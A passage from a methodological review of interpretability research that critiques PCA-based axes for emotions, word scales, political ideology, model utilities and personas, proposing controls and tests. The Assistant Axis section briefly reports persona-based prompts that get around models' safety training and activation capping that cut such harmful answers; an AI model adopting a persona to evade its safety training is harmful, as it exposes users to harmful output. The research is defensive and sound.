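PC1 explains 26% of the variance between emotion averages, which could be a tiny share of the variance in ordinary activations. Every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, so averaging cancels most of the variation due to topic, and step 3 removes more of what emotional and neutral text share.

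Vocabulary is another possible explanation. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) objects that most texts in emotion studies contain explicit emotion words, so probes may detect the words instead of the meaning. The stories here avoid naming their emotion, and Hollowell found no violations in a sample of 300. But they still contain words associated with particular emotions, such as "tremble" for fear and "cry" for sadness. Hollowell therefore averaged the starting vectors of the stories' tokens, without running any layers of Gemma 2 27B. The correlation with valence was 0.48, compared with 0.72 at the layer used for the map. For arousal, it was 0.18, compared with 0.67. Much of the valence axis is thus available from the words alone, while the model's layers construct most of the arousal axis.

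In another test, Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts in which a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, and changed only the dose. In late layers, activation along the "terrified" vector was higher for a dangerous dose than for a safe one. Emotional words can't explain this difference, because they didn't change with the dose.

They also tested whether emotion vectors affect the model's choices between activities. They scored each activity with an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. Typical activities scored from 583 to 2,465. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. This is evidence that the model uses representations of particular emotions, but the researchers didn't push activations along PC1 or PC2.

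### Could arousal be an arch?

Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle, the circumplex, with valence on one axis and arousal on the other. Wartenberg, Ferson and Rohlf treated the circumplex, the archaeologists' horseshoe and the ecologists' arch as the same curved structure, produced by a single underlying ordering.

As with the sentences graded from gloomy to cheerful, a model that represents only valence could produce a PC2 that separates both extremes from the middle. People tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones, so PC2 would correlate with human arousal ratings even though the model did not represent arousal.

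In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found a map that fits this account. In Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, the emotions formed a V, with neutral at the point, pleasant emotions along one arm and unpleasant emotions along the other. Isomap, which measures distance along chains of neighbours, straightened the V and preserved neighbourhoods in one dimension much better than ordinary scaling did. It had almost no advantage with two or more dimensions.

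The researchers attribute the V to a real link between strong valence and high arousal, which also appears in human ratings. But their distance measure could make a straight line look bent even without that link. They defined the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier that separates them, which can't exceed 100%. In Gemma-2-9B the average was already above 90%, so many distances must have been near the ceiling. They report that the main findings also hold with cosine distance, which makes the ceiling a less likely explanation, although cosine distance can also make a straight line look bent.

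Their maps matched human ratings of valence and arousal better than maps with shuffled emotion labels in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers. This doesn't rule out an arch, because shuffling scrambles valence as well as arousal. Shuffling labels only among emotions of similar valence would test arousal separately.

The larger maps are harder to explain as arches. In Gemma 2 27B, "outraged" and "playful" are near one end of PC2, while "depressed" and "serene" are near the other. An arch would put unpleasant emotions such as "outraged" and "depressed" close together, and likewise pleasant ones such as "playful" and "serene".

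Hollowell also found a correlation of only 0.24 between PC2 and the strength of valence in either direction. A pure arch with evenly spaced samples would give about 0.97. Suppose that 0.24 also holds for the 45 rated emotions, and that strength of valence has a correlation of 0.5 with their arousal ratings. Controlling for strength would then lower PC2's correlation with arousal only from 0.67 to 0.65. If the turning point of the arch isn't at the average emotion, 0.24 could understate the curvature, so fitting a parabola would be a better check. Even so, an arch is unlikely to explain most of PC2 in this model.

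### Tests that would settle it

The cleanest test would compare emotions with similar valence. It would fit an arousal direction only to unpleasant emotions, from "depressed" and "lonely" to "furious" and "terrified", and then check whether that direction also separates "serene" from "excited". A valence arch is unlikely to pass this test, because valence barely varies within either set. None of these studies reports such a test, although Hollowell has published the 171 vectors needed to run it.

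Plotting the distances between emotions would also help. If the model represents both valence and arousal, emotions with equal valence should be farther apart the more they differ in arousal. Choi and Weber came closest to this test when they compared distances along chains of neighbours with straight-line distances. In Gemma-2-9B, the chain distance was between 1.0 and 1.8 times the straight-line distance for most pairs. That suggests some curvature, but it doesn't show whether the distances follow valence or arousal ratings.

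Sun and colleagues did intervene on the two dimensions separately. Since no single component captured arousal well, they combined several components to predict the model's ratings of valence and arousal, and made the two resulting directions perpendicular. They then pushed activations along each direction while the model answered 130 neutral prompts, and a separate model scored the answers from 1 to 5:

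| Push | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Towards unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Towards high arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Towards low arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

Pushing valence in either direction raised arousal, as we would expect if extreme emotions are more arousing. Pushing arousal left average valence almost unchanged, but this does not establish that arousal is an independent dimension, because opposite changes in valence could cancel out in the average. If the push made half of the answers ecstatic and half miserable, arousal would rise and average valence would stay the same. We could distinguish this from a change in arousal alone by checking the spread of the valence scores.

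The valence direction also transfers better than the arousal direction. On the 27 emotions used to fit them, the correlations were 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. On 44,728 English words rated by people, the best correlations were 0.71 and 0.23, so the arousal direction accounts for only about 5% of the variation in human arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends on context, which isolated words lack. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) reports that both dimensions organize a map of 9,215 English words, but the mapping method used emotion labels, so the map isn't independent evidence for the axes.

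### How the word list affects the axes

Each emotion word is a sample, so the choice of words affects the components just as the prompt mix does. If most unpleasant words are high in arousal and most pleasant ones are low, PC1 tilts away from valence. If the list has few calm words, arousal accounts for less of the variance.

This may explain why Choi and Weber's map looked more like an arch. They used up to 20 categories from a set of Reddit labels that includes neither calm nor boredom. Without such emotions, arousal is hard to distinguish from strength of feeling.

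Hollowell tested the effect of list size. In random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off PC2 about two times in three, and the median correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. Arousal also moved off PC2 when the components were fitted to only the 45 rated emotions. North's rule predicts this instability. On the full list, PC2 and PC3 explain 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. The sampling error is about 1.4 points with 171 independent emotions, 2.8 with 45 and 3.6 with 27. The real errors are probably larger, because emotions such as "afraid" and "scared" are not really independent.

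Even on the full list, PC2 correlated consistently with arousal only from layer 27 of 46 onwards. In earlier layers, the correlation changed sign several times. Hollowell concluded that the valence result had replicated but not the arousal result.

The list of emotions can also make a model seem negative. In Gemma 2 27B, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the negative half of PC1. For the 161 emotions with ratings in a larger lexicon, human valence ratings predicted that 101 would fall on the negative half, but only 88 did. The negative tilt therefore came from the choice of words on the list.

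The correlation between PC2 and arousal also depended on which model wrote the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues gave both of their models the same two sets of stories, one written by each model. With Apertus's stories, the correlation never exceeded 0.21. With Gemma's, it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories contain clearer signs of arousal.

In Gemma, the correlation between PC1 and valence also fell from its peak to near zero within a few layers on one set of stories, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little. The model probably still represented valence in those layers, and PC1 trading places with another component would produce this pattern.

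A high correlation is weaker evidence when it is based on only a few emotions. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares six emotions across 21 combinations of model and source. The correlation with valence exceeded 0.8 in 14 combinations, and the correlation with arousal exceeded 0.8 in four. With six emotions, an unrelated component would have a correlation above 0.8 or below −0.8 about 6% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the valence result, but the arousal result is less convincing, especially since the combinations share models and sources and so are not independent.

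Agreement between models isn't conclusive either. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports almost the same arrangement of 21 emotions in five models, but leaves open whether the arrangement comes from the models or from how people write about emotions.

### Verdicts on sentiment and arousal

The sentiment column includes the evidence on valence.

| Claim | Sentiment | Arousal |
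|---|---|---|
| Separation | Well supported, including on new words, though the vocabulary alone carries much of the information | Supported in the later layers of larger models, where PC2 separates emotions of similar valence |
| Dominance | Supported among averaged emotion vectors, but untested in ordinary mixed text | Not supported: arousal comes second at best, and its rank depends on the words, stories and layer |
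| Straightness | Untested: Tigges and colleagues reduced graded review labels to two classes, and the V-shaped maps suggest some curvature | Untested, though an arch in valence is unlikely to explain most of PC2 in Gemma 2 27B |
| Transfer | Good for reading sentiment in new kinds of text, weaker for interventions on real reviews | Weak: correlations are low for isolated words and change with the stories |
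| Use | Supported in Pythia, but small in Qwen2.5 with matched controls | Tentative: pushes change the arousal of generated text, but average valence could hide opposite effects |

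## Checking the evidence for value, political and persona axes

The emotion maps had one vector for each emotion, so changing the list of emotions changed the axes. Researchers map adjectives, politicians, policies and fictional characters in the same way, making one vector for each item, usually by averaging activations over many prompts, and then applying PCA to the vectors. The sample size for PCA is the number of items, often a few dozen or a few hundred, no matter how many prompts contributed to each vector.

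When a list is short, a few components explain much of the variance even if the items have nothing in common. If k vectors of equal length are all perpendicular to each other, each component explains 1/(k − 1) of the variance after centring. Three components therefore explain about 10% with 32 items and 60% with six.

### Thirty-two scales for words

Psychologists have long asked people to rate words on scales such as "soft–hard" and found that three dimensions account for most of the ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in activations. They used a survey in which 1,750 people in the United States rated 360 words on 32 scales, with about 24 ratings for each word on each scale. They found each scale's direction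 in a model by averaging the differences between the two words' activations over ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible".

The first three components explained over 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in Llama 3.2 3B and over 33% in Llama 3.1 70B. Kozlowski and Boutyline compare this with 1/32 for each component, the chance level without centring. Leaving out the centring makes sense here because the choice between "soft–hard" and "hard–soft" is arbitrary, and reversing a scale doesn't change the components unless the vectors are centred. For example, if two scales have identical vectors, centring removes the direction they share, but if we reverse one of the scales first, that direction becomes PC1.

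Three components of 32 unrelated directions would explain 9.4%. The smaller model's result is almost five times this chance level, and the larger model's is about three and a half times. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which raises the chance level. In the earlier example with ten wide directions among 4,096, three components of 32 unrelated vectors would explain about 18%. Both results are still higher, but the best comparison would use 32 directions built from random word pairs with the same prompts.

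PC1's share of the variance also depends on which scales are included, because each near-synonym of "good–bad" adds variance to PC1. Kozlowski and Boutyline dropped four scales for being too similar to others, and a stricter or looser rule would have given a different percentage.

They then used canonical correlation analysis to compare the model's three components with the survey's. Each of the 32 scales has three coordinates in the survey and three in the model. The method finds the weighted sum of the survey coordinates and the weighted sum of the model coordinates that correlate best across the scales. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The correlations for all three pairs were high.

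With so few items, the method produces substantial correlations even from noise, because it fits the weights to those items. If the two sets of coordinates were unrelated and normally distributed, the first correlation would average about 0.46 and would exceed 0.63 one time in twenty. If near-synonyms left only 12 effectively independent scales, the average would be about 0.76.

A permutation test that shuffles which survey scale goes with which model direction would show how much of the match is due to chance. A stricter version would keep groups of near-synonyms together when shuffling. Without the weights, the first component matched evaluation in both the survey and the models, while the second and third matched less well. The evidence is therefore stronger for a shared evaluation dimension than for a shared three-dimensional space.

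The steering experiment doesn't depend on PCA. Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activations along one scale and measured how the model rated the word on the other 31. Pushing "piano" towards "beautiful", for example, could make the model more likely to call it soft. Ratings changed more on scales whose directions were closer to that of the pushed scale, a pattern that a generic disturbance would not produce. These changes were much smaller in the 70B model, but so were the changes on the pushed scale itself.

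### Lawmakers and the left–right axis

Researchers can fit an axis to politicians' known positions instead of interpreting PC1. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three models with about 7 billion parameters to write a statement as each of 552 US politicians. They trained linear probes on the output of each attention head to predict DW-NOMINATE, a left–right score calculated from votes in Congress. The two horseshoes of House members also came from this kind of voting data.

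In Llama-2-7b-chat, the best of 1,024 attention heads ranked held-out politicians with a correlation of 0.85. With shuffled scores, the correlation was about 0.15. The best of 1,024 unrelated heads would reach about 0.14 by chance, so selecting the best head doesn't explain the 0.85 correlation.

Party membership could explain much of it. Suppose that the two parties are the same size and that their scores don't overlap. A probe that recognized every politician's party, but ordered the members of each party at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.75. If the rank correlation within each party is r, the overall correlation is

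0.75 + 0.25r

so 0.85 corresponds to an r of only about 0.4. Correlations within each party would therefore be a better test of whether the models represent degrees of conservatism or just two camps.

Kim and colleagues also found that non-linear probes did no better than linear ones in Llama-2 (0.855 against 0.854) and made little difference in the other two models. They take this as support for a linear representation, but a linear probe can predict the score even if the activations follow a curve, as with the graded sentences about sentiment.

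The probes might have memorized scores that go with famous names. Kim and colleagues applied them, without retraining, to prompts about 400 news outlets, and the predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings by politically balanced panels. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses text instead of names. Its probe in Llama 3.1 8B classified 190,491 tweets by members of Congress as Republican or Democratic with an AUROC of 0.935. Each member wrote several hundred of these tweets on average, so a fair test has to put all of a member's tweets in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe can succeed partly by recognizing the writer.

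When Kim and colleagues pushed activations along their probe directions, the models' essays on nine political issues moved left or right as expected. The correlation between the strength of the push and the essay's slant was 0.61 in Llama-2 and about 0.4 in the other two models. They caution that a single left-right axis may poorly describe politics in less polarized countries. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that single political axes can mix different concepts, and use several dimensions instead.

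### Placing models among politicians

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, mapped political values using models' choices instead of their activations. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then used the answers to calculate a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model favours it. For the map, the outcomes were 150 US policy proposals, so each model had a list of 150 utilities. They also had Llama 3.3 70B simulate the choices of more than 30 politicians and party averages. PCA on the combined lists gave a clear left–right PC1, with most models in a tight cluster on the left.

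Mazeika and colleagues warn that the axes have no predefined meaning. The politicians strongly influence them, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 30 politicians are split evenly between −5 and 5 on a left–right scale, and 20 models are all at −4. On a second issue, technology regulation, half of the models are at −2 and half at 2, while the politicians are all at 0. PC1 is then the left–right scale, which explains 92% of the variance, and the models all have the same position on it. If we remove the politicians, PC1 becomes technology regulation, and the models split into two opposing groups.

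A different reference panel could also change which politicians the models appear to resemble, just as Elhaik shifted where Indians appeared on a genetic plot by changing only the other populations.

One model simulated all the politicians, so they share its errors, and it may have made them more partisan than the real people. A better map would fit the components to real voting records and then project the models onto them, using several panels. Distances over all 150 proposals should accompany the map. Mazeika and colleagues also compared models without a projection, on a broader set of outcomes, and found that more capable models had more similar utilities. This supports some clustering of the models, regardless of how accurate the simulated politicians are.

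### Knowing about values and having them

A historian can arrange politicians from left to right without sharing their views. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023), ChatGPT did the same by comparing senators in pairs, and the resulting scale closely matched DW-NOMINATE. Similarly, the prompts for the lawmaker probes asked for someone else's opinion, so those probes are evidence of an axis in the model's knowledge about people.

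In a separate experiment, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a model's utilities from its activations. These probes provide the best candidate for an axis of the model's own preferences, and they were more accurate in larger models. But the utilities come from the model's stated preferences, which could change with its persona.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, instructed models to respond as a liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. They projected 9,493 common words onto a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis, recomputing both axes for each instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B without any instruction, the two projections were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end tended to be nearer the good end (a correlation of 0.75). Under the conservative persona, words nearer the conservative end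 did (0.79). Seven other models changed in similar ways.

Without an instruction, the same model still tended to endorse liberal positions. The angle between the two axes did not reveal this tendency, even though both axes existed. Statements were more informative than single words. Probes trained on uncontroversial moral examples rated most liberal stances as acceptable when the model had no persona. For conservative stances, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and 67% to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

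Changing the model's persona may help distinguish an axis that represents knowledge about politicians from one that represents approval of them. A knowledge axis should put politicians in the same order under every persona, while an approval axis should reverse the order when the persona has opposite political views. An axis that reverses reflects the current persona's preferences, so attributing them to the model also requires showing that they persist across personas.

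### The Assistant Axis

Axes can also describe personas. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five different prompts. The researchers averaged the activations over each character's responses, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 vectors per model. Because some characters have two vectors, each model still has at most 275 independent items.

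PC1 ran from fantastical characters, such as the bard, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The model's ordinary assistant voice was 3% of the range from the reviewer end. On the next nine components, it was at least 27% from either end. The characters' positions on PC1 had correlations above 0.92 between models. On PC2, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between either of them and Gemma.

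The three models agree on PC1, so the axis isn't peculiar to one model. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the axis would appear with other characters or questions, because all three played the same characters and answered the same questions. Lu and colleagues did repeat the analysis with 240 character traits. PC1 then ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive, which they also interpret as similarity to the assistant.

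In the three models, 4, 8 and 19 components explained 70% of the variance among the characters, compared with more than 260 for unrelated vectors. But on 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of the variance. PC1 is therefore dominant among these characters, but may not be in normal use.

The components were nearly identical in the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant. This is weak evidence that the base model has the same axis, because the base model was run on responses that the trained version had written. Steering provides better evidence. When Lu and colleagues steered two base models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models completed "My job is to" with more supportive and professional roles and fewer religious ones.

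The researchers steered the models along the difference between the average assistant activation and the average character activation. This direction had a cosine above 0.71 with PC1 at the middle layer. Pushing away from the assistant made the trained models more likely to adopt another identity. Qwen, for example, claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around the models' safety training.

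They also tried setting a minimum τ for the projection onto the axis v:

h ← h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

The method adds a multiple of v to the activation only when the projection is below a set minimum. For example, if the projection is 2 and the minimum is 5, it adds 3v. The method cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum from a search on the same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller. The axis doesn't measure harmfulness directly, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant.

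### A different list of roles

Lu and colleagues warn that PC1 may not be an assistant axis in every model. It can also change within one model when the roles change. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same 240 questions and also studied Qwen3-32B, but their 75 roles ranged from individuals, such as a worried parent, to the president of the World Bank. At that model's middle layer, PC1 explained 46% of the variance and had a cosine of 0.98 with the direction from small-scale to large-scale roles. That direction had cosines of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis in the two smaller models where they measured the overlap.

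Other lists give still other first components, although the models differ too:

| Items | How the researchers interpret PC1 |
|---|---|
| 275 characters (Lu and colleagues) | Role-playing to assistant-like |
| 75 social roles (Qin and colleagues) | Individual to institutional |
| 385 pairs of personality traits | Intellectual refinement and competence |
| Personas that include refusal and frustration | How far the persona constrains behaviour |

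The third row comes from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), where PC1 explained 37% of the variance, compared with 0.3% expected by chance. The fourth comes from *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026). All four components could reflect real differences between the items, but that doesn't justify calling any of them the main axis of personality in a language model. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) calls such components "exploratory readouts, not established natural persona categories". The choice of list matters in practice when researchers use PC1 as a detector, as *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) does with lists of deceptive and sycophantic personas.

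Qin and colleagues ran several of the controls that persona studies need. They shuffled the five levels of social scale among the roles and rebuilt the direction each time. The real direction matched PC1 better than the shuffled ones did, but it didn't order the levels significantly better, because a direction fitted to shuffled levels also puts them in order. This is the same chance separation seen earlier with random labels. They also found that the middle level, which they left out when fitting the direction, fell between the others, but an unrelated group would tend to land there too. The best evidence for the ordering is that directions fitted to some roles ranked the held-out roles with a correlation of 0.93.

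They also gave every role the same answer to read, so that differences in wording couldn't produce the axis, and the roles stayed in the same order along it. The Assistant Axis would benefit from this control, because bards and consultants write very differently. Another test varied tone and social scale separately. Formal language moved Qwen3-8B's activations at the end of the role prompt nearly as far along the axis as a two-level change in social scale did, so the axis partly reflects formality.

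Steering moderately raised the social scale of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to twelve prompts about personal problems, from 2.0 to 3.2 out of 5. Steering along random directions or the Assistant Axis did not reproduce the shift.

### Which claims each study tested

| Study | Claims tested, and how | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Dominance, by the variance among 32 scales; use, by spillover between scales | No permutation test for the match with the survey |
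| Kim and colleagues | Separation, on held-out politicians; transfer, to news outlets; use, by steering essays | Degrees of ideology within each party |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Dominance, among stated choices; separation, by probes for utilities | The map isn't made from activations and depends on its panel |
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Transfer, across personas, where moral judgments on disputed issues reverse; use, by spillover under each persona | Which preferences persist across personas |
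| Lu and colleagues | Dominance, among characters; transfer, to traits and base models; use, by steering and a minimum projection | Writing style as an explanation for PC1 |
| Qin and colleagues | Dominance, among social roles; transfer, to held-out roles; use, by steering compared with random directions | Separating social scale from formality |

None of these studies compared distances between levels to test whether the path through them is straight. Qin and colleagues have the most suitable data, with five graded levels and 15 roles at each. Along their direction, the level averages for Qwen3-8B were 0.5, 11.1, 17.3, 22.6 and 23.3, so the top two almost coincide in the projection. The levels may be unequally spaced on a straight line, or the path may turn in a direction that the projection leaves out. Comparing the distances between the level averages in the full activation space would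 show which.
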